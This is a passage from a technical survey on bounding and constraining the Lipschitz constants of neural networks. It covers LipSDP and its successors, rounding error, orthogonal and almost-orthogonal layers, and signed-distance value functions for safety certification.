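*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, which finds such weights automatically for a whole network. It finds the smallest L² that a proof of this form can establish with non-negative weights. The proof works exactly when a certain matrix has no eigenvalue of the wrong sign. The matrix depends linearly on L² and the weights, so the search is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem whose global optimum a solver can find. Syed and Hu show that the product bound corresponds to one permitted choice of weights, so LipSDP's optimum is never worse than the product.

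LipSDP can also be as loose as the product bound. If one sign in the block is flipped, the block computes relu(x) − relu(−x) = x. The true constant is still 1 and the product is still 2, but LipSDP now also gives 2. LipSDP knows the ReLU only through a slope inequality that the identity function also satisfies, so its bound must hold for the block with identity activations, which computes x − (−x) = 2x. For five such blocks, LipSDP gives 32.

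LipSDP's performance on trained networks therefore has to be tested. Fazlyab and colleagues tested it on networks with five hidden layers trained to recognise handwritten digits. Its bounds were tighter than those of two rival methods, and they reported that the bounds almost coincide with the true constant. To estimate the true constant, they multiplied all the weight matrices together and treated the norm of the product as a lower bound. But this norm need not be a lower bound. In the block with the flipped sign, the matrices multiply to 2, although the constant is 1. The experiments are therefore good evidence that LipSDP improves on older bounds, but weak evidence that it is nearly exact.

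The most accurate of the three original versions of LipSDP is wrong. It adds inequalities that link pairs of neurons by applying the slope condition to the difference between them, but this difference need not satisfy the condition. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample, a two-neuron network that closely follows a cosine, so its steepest slope is about 1. The faulty version accepts any positive bound for this network, however small. The versions with one weight per neuron or one per layer remain valid. A recent review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), still states LipSDP with the disproved lemma, so anyone who implements the method should check that LipSDP's weight matrix is diagonal.

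### Cost and successors

With one weight per neuron, Fazlyab and colleagues took 5 seconds to bound the Lipschitz constant of a network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons. A layer of 3,000 neurons took 735 seconds, about 140 times as long for six times as many neurons. For a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons each, they bounded five-layer pieces separately and multiplied the results, which took 12 minutes. The product is still a valid bound, but splitting loses some accuracy wherever two pieces meet.

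Later methods use the fact that LipSDP's matrix links only neighbouring layers. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) breaks the matrix condition into smaller ones and gives the same bounds. *ECLipsE* (2024) turns the condition into an equivalent sequence of small problems, one per layer, so computation grows only linearly with depth. However, it fixes each layer's weights before it reaches the later layers, so those weights may not suit the whole network. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces each small problem with a formula. In practice, its bound falls between the product bound and LipSDP's, as it does for the five |x| blocks.

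| Five blocks in sequence | \|x\| = relu(x) + relu(−x) | x = relu(x) − relu(−x) |
|---|---|---|
| True constant | 1 | 1 |
| Product of norms | 32 | 32 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 5.7 | 32 |
| LipSDP | 1 | 32 |

Syed and Hu generalise the formula by multiplying each layer's weights by a factor c between 0 and 2, where c = 1 gives ECLipsE-Fast. For the |x| blocks, c = 1.9 lowers the bound from 5.7 to 1.14, but for the blocks with the flipped sign, c = 1 is already best. The best factor depends on the network, so it makes sense to try several and keep the smallest bound.

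*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) extends the layer-by-layer method to bounds that hold only in a chosen region of inputs, which a later section discusses. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) applies the scalable bounds to networks inside feedback loops and notes that ECLipsE's memory use does not grow with depth. It does grow with width, because each small problem involves the full weight matrices of neighbouring layers. Syed and Hu call scaling LipSDP to very large networks an open problem and consider the product the most popular bound for them. A value network with a dozen inputs and a few hundred neurons per layer is small enough even for the 2019 version of LipSDP.

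### Why not compute the constant exactly?

A ReLU network is linear wherever the same neurons stay active, so its exact Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm over all the patterns of active neurons that can occur. A network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns. According to Xu and Sivaranjani, Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the constant is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for all networks is unlikely to exist. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists exact methods, such as mixed-integer programming and branch-and-bound, that take exponential time in the worst case.

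The Lipschitz constant is easier to compute for a value function with few state variables. The car has two, so if its network has one hidden layer of 100 neurons, each neuron switches on along a line in the plane. The 100 lines cut the plane into at most 5,051 regions, and a program can compute the gradient norm in every region and take the largest. With the drone race's twelve state variables, the same layer could produce about 10¹⁵ regions.

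### What sampled slopes can support

The ratio |V̂(x) − V̂(y)| / ‖x − y‖ is at most L for any two distinct states x and y, so the largest ratio in a sample is a lower bound on L, as is the largest sampled gradient norm. More samples may raise the estimate, but they cannot rule out a steeper slope elsewhere. For example, the function relu(1000(x − 0.5)) − relu(1000(x − 0.501)) rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0.5 and x = 0.501 and is flat everywhere else. If its gradient is sampled at 1,000 random points between 0 and 1, all of them miss the rise with probability 0.37, giving an estimate of 0 instead of 1,000. In twelve dimensions, a steep region a tenth as wide as the domain along every axis fills only 10⁻¹² of the domain's volume. A deterministic certificate must hold for every state, including those in such a region, so it cannot rely on a sampled estimate of L.

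Extreme-value methods estimate a function's largest slope from the largest slopes in a sample. In *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) use samples to certify systems whose dynamics are unknown. Their main theorem requires an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the conditions they check. Without one, they suggest fitting a reverse Weibull distribution to observed maximum slopes and using its upper endpoint as the constant.

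This choice of distribution assumes that the slopes have a finite maximum, that the maxima come from large independent batches, and that slopes close to the maximum become rare in a regular way. The steep climb above violates the last assumption, because its gradient is 1,000 on a thousandth of the interval and 0 elsewhere, so there are no intermediate slopes to extrapolate from. Even when the assumptions hold, the fitted endpoint has a statistical error and may be too low. The theorem's confidence level doesn't account for this error, because it is calculated as if the constant were known. There may be no better option when the dynamics are unknown, but the weights of V̂ are known, so its constant doesn't have to be estimated this way.

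### Rounding error

All the bounds so far apply to a network that computes with exact real numbers, but computers round, usually to about seven significant digits (float32) or sixteen (float64). Murray points out that the rounded network is not Lipschitz, because rounding can make its outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed amount, however close the inputs are.

Murray tested whether Lipschitz bounds are loose enough to make up for floating-point rounding error, using a formally verified certifier for image classifiers built by Tobler and colleagues. The certifier guarantees that no image within a given distance of the original changes the classifier's answer. Murray found false guarantees in float32, but only at distances between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the distances people normally use, a search found none for ordinarily trained networks.

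The result changed when Murray deliberately added a million to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. This leaves the network almost unchanged in exact arithmetic, but in float32 the large intermediate numbers cause large rounding errors. The altered digit classifier kept an accuracy of 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those approvals were false. Biases do not affect any of the Lipschitz bounds, so no such bound can reveal the problem.

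Murray's remedy keeps the exact network's L and bounds the rounding error separately. For a value network with a single output, the same argument gives the condition

V̂(x₀) − L r − E₀ − E_r > 0,

where V̂(x₀) is the computed value, E₀ bounds the rounding error at x₀ and E_r bounds it at every state within r. Both are needed because the Lipschitz inequality holds only between exact outputs. To calculate them, Murray goes through the network layer by layer, multiplying the error so far by roughly the layer's norm and adding the layer's own rounding error, which grows with the size of the numbers in it.

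In float32, the share of certified test images fell from 95.7 to 95.5 per cent for handwritten digits, but from 46.1 to 18.9 per cent for the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Murray attributes the difference to the ratio of the input vector's length to the certified radius, which is 207 for CIFAR-10. For the car at (50, 20) with a radius of 0.15, this ratio is about 360. A small value network accumulates less rounding error than an image classifier, but rescaling the state is still wise, as is running the network in float64, where Murray's certifier lost no certified images. Rounding matters most where the value is close to zero. A single float32 operation on numbers near 1 can be off by 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is more than half of the 10⁻⁷ that the reach-avoid example gave at x = 0.4.

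Calculating L also involves rounding. Tobler and colleagues avoided this by using exact fractions, which took tens of hours for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Murray runs Gram iteration in float64 and adds a proven bound on the rounding error at each step. This takes 19.5 seconds for the whole network and agrees with the exact method to within a relative difference of 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. A semidefinite solver may return an L that is slightly too low, because it stops once its conditions hold to within a small tolerance. Before using that L in a certificate, one should raise it slightly and recheck the matrix condition with arithmetic that accounts for rounding.

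## How are networks built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most one?

Engineers can bound a network's Lipschitz constant before training by building every layer to have a constant of at most 1. By the product bound, the whole network then has a constant of at most 1, and multiplying its output by L makes the bound L. This avoids solving a semidefinite program after training. But the network may be much flatter than the bound allows. If each of ten layers shortens the gradient by 10 per cent, the slope of the output is at most 0.35. At a distance of 0.3 from its zero level set, the network outputs at most about 0.1, so it certifies a radius of about 0.1, where a network with slope 1 could certify 0.3.

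The ReLU block for |x| has this problem. Dividing both of its matrices by √2 reduces their norms to 1, but the block then computes |x|/2. Five of these blocks in sequence have the intended product bound of 1, but they compute |x|/32 instead of |x|.

### Why ReLU layers cannot use the full slope

In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) consider networks in which every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1 and every activation, like the ReLU, acts on one neuron at a time, never decreases and has Lipschitz constant 1. They prove that any such network is linear if the gradient of its output has length 1 at almost every input.

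The proof follows the gradient back through the layers. At a given input, the gradient is the product

W_m D_{m−1} W_{m−1} … D₁ W₁,

where each D is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of one layer's activations, all between 0 and 1. No factor can lengthen a vector, so the product has length 1 only if nothing gets shorter on the way. The last weight matrix is a single row w. Both w and wD_{m−1} must have length 1, so

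Σ (1 − D_i²) w_i² = 0,

where D_i is the slope of neuron i in the last hidden layer. No term is negative, so every neuron has either slope 1 or weight zero. The neurons with weight zero do not affect the output, and the activations of the others do nothing except perhaps add a constant. The last two weight matrices therefore merge into one, whose norm is again at most 1, and the argument repeats until a single linear layer is left.

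The theorem still allows a ReLU network to reach slope 1 in some places if it is flatter in others. Anil and colleagues saw this trade-off when they trained networks to recognise handwritten digits with the Lipschitz constant limited to 10. Their ReLU networks reached maximum slopes closer to 8. In the worst case, about a tenth of the neurons were active on every input, so they acted linearly. For a value function, this loss of slope matters most if the target is steep everywhere, as a signed distance is.

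### Sorting keeps the gradient's length

Anil and colleagues replace the ReLU with GroupSort, an activation that splits a layer's neurons into groups and sorts the numbers within each group. With groups of two, the activation is called MaxMin and turns a pair (a, b) into (max{a, b}, min{a, b}). Sorting only reorders the numbers, so it preserves the vector's length. Its derivative is a permutation matrix, so it also preserves the gradient's length during backpropagation. The theorem does not apply to MaxMin because each output depends on two neurons.

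With MaxMin, two layers of norm 1 are enough to compute |x| exactly:

1. The first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2.
2. MaxMin sorts the pair into (|x|, −|x|)/√2.
3. The second layer subtracts the second entry from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|.

Anil and colleagues measured how much of the allowed slope a network can use by training 1-Lipschitz networks to tell two probability distributions apart. They scored each network by the difference between its average outputs on the two distributions. They chose the distributions so that the best possible score was exactly 1, which a cone with slope 1 would reach. With 128 inputs and a depth of 3, ReLU networks scored 0.51, MaxMin networks 0.87, and networks that sorted each whole layer 1.00. At a depth of 7, ReLU networks scored 0.60 and MaxMin networks 0.95. However, they found that networks that sorted whole layers were often harder to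 train than MaxMin networks.

### What sorting networks can approximate

Anil and colleagues also prove that sorting networks can approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set to any accuracy. Distance here can be any p-norm, including the ordinary Euclidean one. The networks use MaxMin, and their weights satisfy

‖W₁‖_{p,∞} = 1 and ‖W_k‖_∞ = 1 for every later layer.

For Euclidean distance, the first condition means that the longest row of W₁ has length 1. The second means that the absolute values in each row of W_k add up to at most 1, and to exactly 1 in at least one row.

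The proof places two networks f and g side by side and applies MaxMin to their outputs, which gives max{f, g} and min{f, g} without increasing the Lipschitz constant. A family of 1-Lipschitz functions that is closed under maxima and minima can approximate any other 1-Lipschitz function if it can also match any two values that the Lipschitz bound allows at any two points. This construction suits safety value functions because their Bellman equation also uses minima and maxima.

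Running two networks side by side means stacking their matrices. Stacking does not alter any row, so it leaves the ∞-norm unchanged, but it can raise the spectral norm. For example, the map from x to (x, x) has spectral norm √2, although each of its rows has norm 1. The theorem therefore does not cover networks whose layers all have spectral norm 1, the kind people usually train. Anil and colleagues left that case open, though they found no 1-Lipschitz function that such networks failed to approximate in practice. In their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), Brau, Piras and colleagues still caution that the result does not transfer immediately. ReLU networks can also approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function if they have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. *Lipschitz Thinking* credits this result to *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025).

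### Orthogonal weight matrices

Sorting only helps if the weight matrices also preserve the gradient. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, and the spectral norm is the largest of them. Spectral normalization limits only the largest, so the others can shrink. An orthogonal matrix is a square matrix whose singular values all equal 1, so it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. Anil and colleagues show that any network whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere can be written with weight matrices whose singular values all equal 1.

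They compared the two constraints by estimating the distance between real digit images and the output of an image generator. Every valid estimate is a lower bound on this distance, so a higher estimate is closer to the true value. Replacing spectral normalization with orthogonal weights raised the estimate from 0.95 to 1.40 for ReLU networks and from 1.36 to 2.16 for MaxMin networks.

Even the combination allows a steep slope without guaranteeing one. Suppose the first layer maps x to (x, x)/√2, MaxMin follows, and the last layer subtracts the second entry from the first and divides by √2. Both layers have singular value 1, but the output is 0 for every x. The gradient vanishes during backpropagation through the first layer, which has more outputs than inputs and so cannot preserve every gradient. A value network with a few state variables as input and hundreds of neurons always has such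 a layer.

**Björck orthogonalization** starts from an unconstrained matrix A and repeats the step

A ← A (I + ½(I − AᵀA)).

Each step changes a singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999. If s is between 0 and 2, the result is at most 1 in absolute value. A matrix whose starting norm is at most 2 therefore meets the Lipschitz bound after one step, but preserving gradients requires convergence. Small singular values converge slowly, and 0.01 takes about ten steps to reach 0.5. Anil and colleagues run two or three steps during training and at least 15 at the end. One step took them 0.02 seconds for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. Training also requires keeping the intermediate matrices in memory, but the finished network stores only the final matrix and runs at normal speed.

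The older Parseval networks make the same correction after each weight update, but typically with a factor such as 0.0003 instead of ½. The weights can then drift away from orthogonality faster than the correction restores it, so this method does not guarantee a bound.

**The Cayley transform** needs no iteration. It starts from a skew-symmetric matrix A, one with Aᵀ = −A, and computes

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

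Q is exactly orthogonal for every such A. In two dimensions, A has a single free number a, and Q is a rotation by 2 arctan a. The bound and gradient preservation hold throughout training, apart from rounding. Each update requires one matrix inverse per layer. Convolutions need an inverse for each spatial frequency, so time and memory grow with the size of the image. For 3 × 3 kernels on 32 × 32 images, the transform takes about 170 times as much memory as the weights.

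**The matrix exponential** I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … is also orthogonal when A is skew-symmetric. Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC) apply this series to a convolution. They first scale the kernel to norm 1, then compute five terms during training and twelve in the finished network. The bound and gradient preservation hold exactly only for the infinite series, but the omitted terms have a total norm of at most 0.01 after five terms and less than 10⁻⁸ after twelve. Each term requires another convolution of the input, even after training, and training also requires storing the results. For an ordinary weight matrix, a program can instead compute the exponential once and store it.

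### Layers that may shrink the gradient

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, rescale the columns of a matrix instead of making it orthogonal. Their method, AOL, multiplies column i of an arbitrary matrix P by

D_i = (Σ_j |(PᵀP)_ij|)^(−1/2).

The rescaled matrix PD has norm at most 1 for every P. For any vector v, ‖PDv‖² is the sum of (PᵀP)_ij D_i v_i D_j v_j over all i and j. The product D_i v_i D_j v_j is at most ½(D_i²v_i² + D_j²v_j²) in absolute value. Multiplying each of these bounds by |(PᵀP)_ij| and summing gives Σ_i D_i² v_i² Σ_j |(PᵀP)_ij|, which equals ‖v‖².

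AOL therefore gives a guaranteed bound from one matrix product, without iteration, and adds no computation to the finished network. Gradients keep their length only if the columns of P are perpendicular. For example, two columns of length 1 at an angle of 60° give singular values of 1 and 0.58 after rescaling. Training tends to make the columns nearly perpendicular. In a trained layer that Prach and Lampert examined, most pairs of columns were close to perpendicular, but a few clearly were not.

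*A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) combines the AOL rescaling with a residual connection. The resulting SLL layer computes

x − 2PD² relu(Pᵀx + b).

Its bound follows from the slope inequality behind LipSDP. Let the input change by δ, the ReLU inputs by Δz = Pᵀδ and the ReLU outputs by a. The squared length of the output change is then at most

‖δ‖² − 4 Σ D_i² a_i(Δz_i − a_i).

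No term of the sum is negative, so the output change is at most as long as δ. If x is a single number and P = 1, the layer computes x − 2relu(x) = −|x|, whose slope has magnitude 1 on both sides of zero. This does not contradict the linearity theorem, because the residual connection carries the input past the ReLU. Larger SLL layers can still shorten gradients. They also multiply each input by two matrices, P and Pᵀ, so the finished network needs about twice as much computation as an ordinary one.

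The convex potential layer (CPL) is older and has the same form, but with 1/‖P‖² in place of D². Implementations estimate ‖P‖ by power iteration, which may underestimate it, so a certificate needs a guaranteed upper bound on ‖P‖ for the final weights.

Sandwich layers, from *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023), place the ReLU between two matrices that training adjusts together. Apart from a scaling that one can absorb into the bias, the layer computes

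√2 Aᵀ relu(√2 Bx + b), where AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

A version of the Cayley transform produces A and B, so the bound is exact at every step. Gradients may still shrink, however. With A = (1, 1)ᵀ/√2 and B = (1, −1)ᵀ/√2, the layer computes relu(x) + relu(−x) = |x|. It can do this because the condition applies to the two matrices jointly, whereas the linearity theorem assumes that each has norm at most 1. Sandwich layers can represent every network for which LipSDP proves the chosen bound. They need a matrix inverse at each update and about twice as many parameters as other layers of the same width.

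Published results disagree on how well sandwich layers train. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* reports that a model with 3 million parameters matched an SLL model with 118 million on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. But the *Technical Appendix of “1-Lipschitz Layers Compared”* (2024) reports gradients that almost vanished in a deep convolutional network, falling from 0.18 at the last layer to 3 × 10⁻⁷ at the first. In a value network with three or four layers, gradients have fewer layers over which to shrink. Control engineers already use sandwich layers to estimate a system's state from measurements, for example in *Synthesis of Data-Driven Nonlinear State Observers using Lipschitz-Bounded Neural Networks* (2023).

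### A controlled comparison

Published scores for these layers are hard to compare because the networks differ in size, training time and data. Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) tested seven layer types in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, using the same convolutional architecture, loss function, optimiser and MaxMin activation for each. They used four sets of photographs and model sizes from 1.5 to 100 million parameters. Each model trained for a fixed time rather than a fixed number of passes through the data, so slow layers got fewer passes. For each setting, they chose the learning rate and weight decay from 16 random trials.

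The main measure was certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a proof that no perturbation up to a given length changes the answer. The table gives the best result across the model sizes after 24 hours, for perturbations of length 36/255. The last column gives how many passes through the CIFAR data a medium-sized model completed in two hours.

| Layer | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny ImageNet (%) | Imagenette (%) | Passes in 2 h |
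|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC (exponential) | 66.3 | 34.9 | 21.2 | 78.4 | 201 |
| CPL | 65.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 | 82.4 | 522 |
| LOT | 64.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | – | 11 |
| SLL | 62.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 | 78.0 | 353 |
| AOL | 61.5 | 31.4 | 21.0 | 79.9 | 367 |
| BCOP (Björck) | 61.5 | 31.2 | 17.2 | 80.1 | 94 |
| Cayley | 61.1 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 75.8 | 70 |

BCOP makes several matrices orthogonal with Björck steps and builds an orthogonal convolution from them. LOT computes V(VᵀV)^(−1/2) with ten steps of Newton's method. Its largest model did not fit into 80 GB of memory.

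No layer scored best on every dataset. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall because it scores well without needing much computing power, SOC if computing power is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP if the trained network must run fast. They report one score per setting and no measure of spread, so differences of about a point may be noise.

CPL can shrink gradients, yet it beat BCOP and Cayley on all four datasets, so exact orthogonality was evidently not decisive. Prach and colleagues found no sign of vanishing gradients in the layers that may shrink them. They suggest that the best layers are those that can easily pass their input through unchanged, as CPL, SLL and SOC can. The results only partly fit this explanation, because LOT beat SLL on all three datasets for which LOT has a score.

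### Larger networks and faulty code

The best published certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at this radius rose from 58.2 per cent for an early BCOP network to 78.1 per cent for a 2024 network that used a different orthogonal layer. The later network also had about 25 times as many parameters and was trained partly on artificial images, so the layer accounts for only part of the improvement.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) start with an orthogonal matrix W and multiply it at each update by exp(A), where A is a small skew-symmetric matrix computed from the gradient. This avoids the computation needed to convert free parameters into orthogonal matrices. Because A is small, the first few terms of the series for exp(A) are enough, and an update adds at most five matrix multiplications. They trained models with one to two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet for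 perturbations of length 1 by up to 8 per cent over earlier Lipschitz networks.

Their shortest series, I + A + A²/2, makes the norm slightly too large. At the sizes of A for which they use it, one update can raise the norm by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷, and a thousand updates by up to 0.02 per cent. They therefore replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every pass through the data. Anyone who uses such a network in a certificate should do this once more on the final weights, or measure their norm.

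Coding errors can also break a guarantee that is correct on paper. The technical appendix describes a published orthogonal convolution whose code produced layers with Lipschitz constants well above 1. In *Orthogonium*, a library of such layers, Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) also report that their tests found critical errors in existing implementations. A quick test is to pass a batch of inputs through the network and measure the spread of each layer's outputs around their mean. A 1-Lipschitz layer cannot increase this spread, so any increase reveals a fault. Passing this test does not prove that a layer is 1-Lipschitz, so a certificate still needs a sound upper bound on the norm of every stored matrix, such as the one from Gram iteration.

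### From photographs to value functions

These rankings may not carry over to safety values. A classifier only has to give the right class the highest score, whereas a value network has to match a numerical target, which changes during training because the Bellman update computes it from the network itself. The cone experiment of Anil and colleagues is closer to this task, since the distance to a point obstacle is a cone, and it suggests that the choice between ReLU and MaxMin matters a good deal. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) observes that fitting the training data generally seems harder for 1-Lipschitz networks than generalising from it. That is a concern for a value network because an error near the boundary can reverse the sign of its output.

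The methods differ little in computation time for a network with a dozen inputs and a few hundred neurons per layer, because most of the differences come from convolutions and inverting a 256 × 256 matrix at every update takes little time. MaxMin with Björck or Cayley weights is therefore a reasonable first choice for such a network, although none of these experiments tested it on a safety value.

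The scale of the inputs may matter more than the type of layer. At speeds up to 40 m/s, the braking car's value V = d − v²/10 has a Lipschitz constant of 8.06, almost all of it due to speed. A network with that limit could change with distance about eight times as fast as V does. Multiplying the speed by 8 before it enters the network lowers the constant to 1.41, and a certified radius r then extends r metres in distance and r/8 m/s in speed.

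## What does a Lipschitz limit cost where the safe set has a sharp boundary?

A network with a limited slope can still separate safe states from unsafe ones, because the signed distance to the boundary of the safe set has slope 1 and the correct sign on each side. But the limit makes the network's estimate of the value function V less accurate. If V jumps by 1 at the boundary, every network with a finite Lipschitz constant is off by at least 0.5 somewhere, however large the constant. This error matters for critics, the value networks used in reinforcement learning, because they learn to match numerical targets, not just safe and unsafe labels.

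### A function with slope 1 and the right sign

Suppose the safe set is closed, so it contains its boundary. Let s(x) be the signed distance from x to that boundary, positive inside the set and negative outside. Then s(x) ≥ 0 exactly when x is safe.

The function s has Lipschitz constant 1, meaning that |s(x) − s(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖ for any two states x and y. If x and y are on the same side of the boundary and z is the boundary point nearest to y, the path from x through y to z has length ‖x − y‖ + |s(y)|, so |s(x)| ≤ ‖x − y‖ + |s(y)|. The same holds with x and y exchanged, which gives the bound. If x is safe and y is not, the straight line between them crosses the boundary at some point z, so |s(x)| ≤ ‖x − z‖ and |s(y)| ≤ ‖z − y‖. Since s(x) and s(y) have opposite signs, |s(x) − s(y)| = |s(x)| + |s(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖.

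The result requires the straight line between two states to lie inside the domain. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) states it too generally, for every path-connected domain, with s defined as the distance to the nearest point of the other class. For example, in a U-shaped domain whose arms are 1 apart, with the left half safe and the right half unsafe, two states that face each other at the tops of the arms get the values 1 and −1, so the slope between them is 2. An engineer who cuts obstacles out of the state space should therefore label the removed states as well.

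Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, use signed distances to argue that a Lipschitz limit does not weaken a classifier. They also point out, more simply, that dividing an ordinary network's output by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same decision boundary. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 photographs with random labels, which it could only memorise. They also fitted the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, a closed curve covered in small spikes, using five layers of 128 neurons. They stopped training on a 400 × 400 grid once the mean absolute error was below 1, so errors at the tips of the spikes could be larger. They concede that the limit reduces what a network can express in regression, which is how critics learn.

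Signed distance also tolerates approximation errors well. If a network is within 0.001 of s everywhere, its sign can be wrong only within 0.001 of the boundary. In the reach-avoid example with γ = 0.95, the value near the boundary is 0.0147e^{5.15} at distance e, so an error of 0.001 can reverse the sign at points up to 0.59 from the boundary.

### Training a network to output distances

The usual way to train such a network needs only a label for each sample, y = 1 for safe and y = −1 for unsafe. If g is the network, the hinge-Kantorovich–Rubinstein loss of a sample x is

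−y g(x) + λ max{0, m − y g(x)}.

The first term rewards large positive outputs at safe states and large negative outputs at unsafe ones. Since g has Lipschitz constant 1, it must use its full slope to separate the two. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises any output that is not on the correct side of zero by at least m. This penalty is necessary because the first term does not fix the position of the boundary. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe samples, adding a constant to g leaves the first term unchanged. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues prove that minimising the first term alone can give an error rate arbitrarily close to one half.

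In *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields*, Coiffier and Béthune (2024) use this loss to represent solid objects, with positive values outside. They prove a result for the case where all training samples lie more than m from the surface. Among 1-Lipschitz functions with no penalty, the one that minimises the first term equals the signed distance at every point more than m from the surface, and differs from the signed distance by at most 2m elsewhere.

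The proof requires that a ball of radius slightly more than m fit against the surface from both sides at every point, a condition missing from the theorem's statement. If the object is an obstacle and part of it is a wall thinner than 2m, every point inside the wall is within m of the surface, so the wall contributes no unsafe samples. The best function then does not account for the wall and can be positive inside it, which is the dangerous kind of error. In practice, Coiffier and Béthune do not exclude samples near the surface, so a thin wall does contribute some unsafe samples, but including them adds an error of about m.

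Their network had 20 SLL layers of width 128 and 330,000 parameters. They scaled each object to fit a box with sides of length 1 and set m = 0.01. In one test, they compared the network's output at 100,000 random points with the distance to its own zero level set. The network never overestimated this distance, whereas the unconstrained networks they tested sometimes did. This result follows from the Lipschitz bound, but the test does not measure how far the zero level set is from the real surface. When the true distances were available, a squared-error fit with the same layers reproduced the surface more accurately than the label-based loss. They also report a trade-off between the accuracy of the surface and the quality of the gradient far from it.

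Robot data often contain safe states only. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) addresses the corresponding problem in classification by generating negative samples, moving random points along the network's gradient towards the current boundary. In the paper's theorem, the optimal network equals s + m, the signed distance plus the margin, so it is still positive slightly outside the true set. A safety application would need to subtract m from the network's output.

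They tested whether the network ranked images of one class above images of the others. On handwritten digits it ranked a random pair correctly 95.5 per cent of the time, with a guarantee of 78.4 per cent against perturbations of length 36/255. On CIFAR-10 these figures were 57.4 and 38.4 per cent, where guessing would give 50. With cats as the known class and dogs as the unknown one, the first figure barely exceeded 55. They attribute this last result to the use of Euclidean distance between pixels, which is a poor measure of how images differ in content. Distance between states is easier to interpret, but the state variables still need sensible units.

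Later work on surfaces keeps the 1-Lipschitz layers but has difficulty representing fine detail. *Surface Reconstruction from Range Scans Under Visibility Constraints* (2026) observes that the constraint can leave a network's slopes far below the limit. Blurred detail is commonly sharpened by feeding the network sines and cosines of each coordinate at increasing frequencies, but these change quickly with the input. With six frequencies, the bound on the Lipschitz constant rises from 1 to 37. *First-Hit Photoconsistency for Neural Surface Reconstruction* (2026) therefore divides the output by the largest gradient norm at 32,000 sampled points. This may be adequate for drawing surfaces, but a sampled estimate cannot support a certificate.

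### The smallest possible error in value

For a bounded value V and a limit L, the smallest worst-case error of any L-Lipschitz function is

E = ½ sup over x, y of ( |V(x) − V(y)| − L‖x − y‖ ).

No function can do better. Suppose g has Lipschitz constant L and is within some error e of V everywhere. Then

V(x) − V(y) ≤ g(x) + e − g(y) + e ≤ L‖x − y‖ + 2e,

so e is at least half of V(x) − V(y) − L‖x − y‖ for every pair of states.

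To see that some function achieves E, define

g(x) = E + inf over y of ( V(y) + L‖x − y‖ ).

Each term in the infimum is L-Lipschitz in x, so g is too. Taking y = x gives g(x) ≤ V(x) + E. By the definition of E, V(y) + L‖x − y‖ is at least V(x) − 2E for every y, so g(x) ≥ V(x) − E.

If V jumps by 1, we can choose x and y as close together as we like on opposite sides of the jump, so E is at least 0.5 for every L. If V instead rises by 1 over a width of 0.1, a slope of 10, the error is ½(1 − 0.1) = 0.45 at L = 1, 0.25 at L = 5 and zero at L = 10. The braking car's value d − v²/10 has no jump, but its Lipschitz constant is 8.06 at speeds up to 40 m/s. A network limited to L = 4, with speed in its original units, is off by at least 21 m somewhere.

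The Lipschitz function with the smallest error can have the wrong sign at some states. In the undiscounted reach-avoid example, V is about 0.5 just inside the boundary at x = 0.5 and −1.5 on it. The jump is 2, so E is about 1, and a function that achieves this error must be at most −0.5 at the boundary. With L = 1, it is negative at every state within 0.5 of the boundary, including those on the inner side, which are all safe. The signed distance has the correct sign everywhere, but its error at the boundary is 1.5.

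If errors must never make an unsafe state look safe, one can leave out the E in the definition of g. The result never exceeds V, so it is positive only at safe states, but its largest error is 2E. In the same example, it is negative at safe states within 1.5/L of the boundary. Replacing every value of V below −c with −c narrows this strip to c/L, because the function then has to fall only to −c instead of −1.5. A training target for safety therefore doesn't need large negative values.

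### Why a larger limit does not certify more

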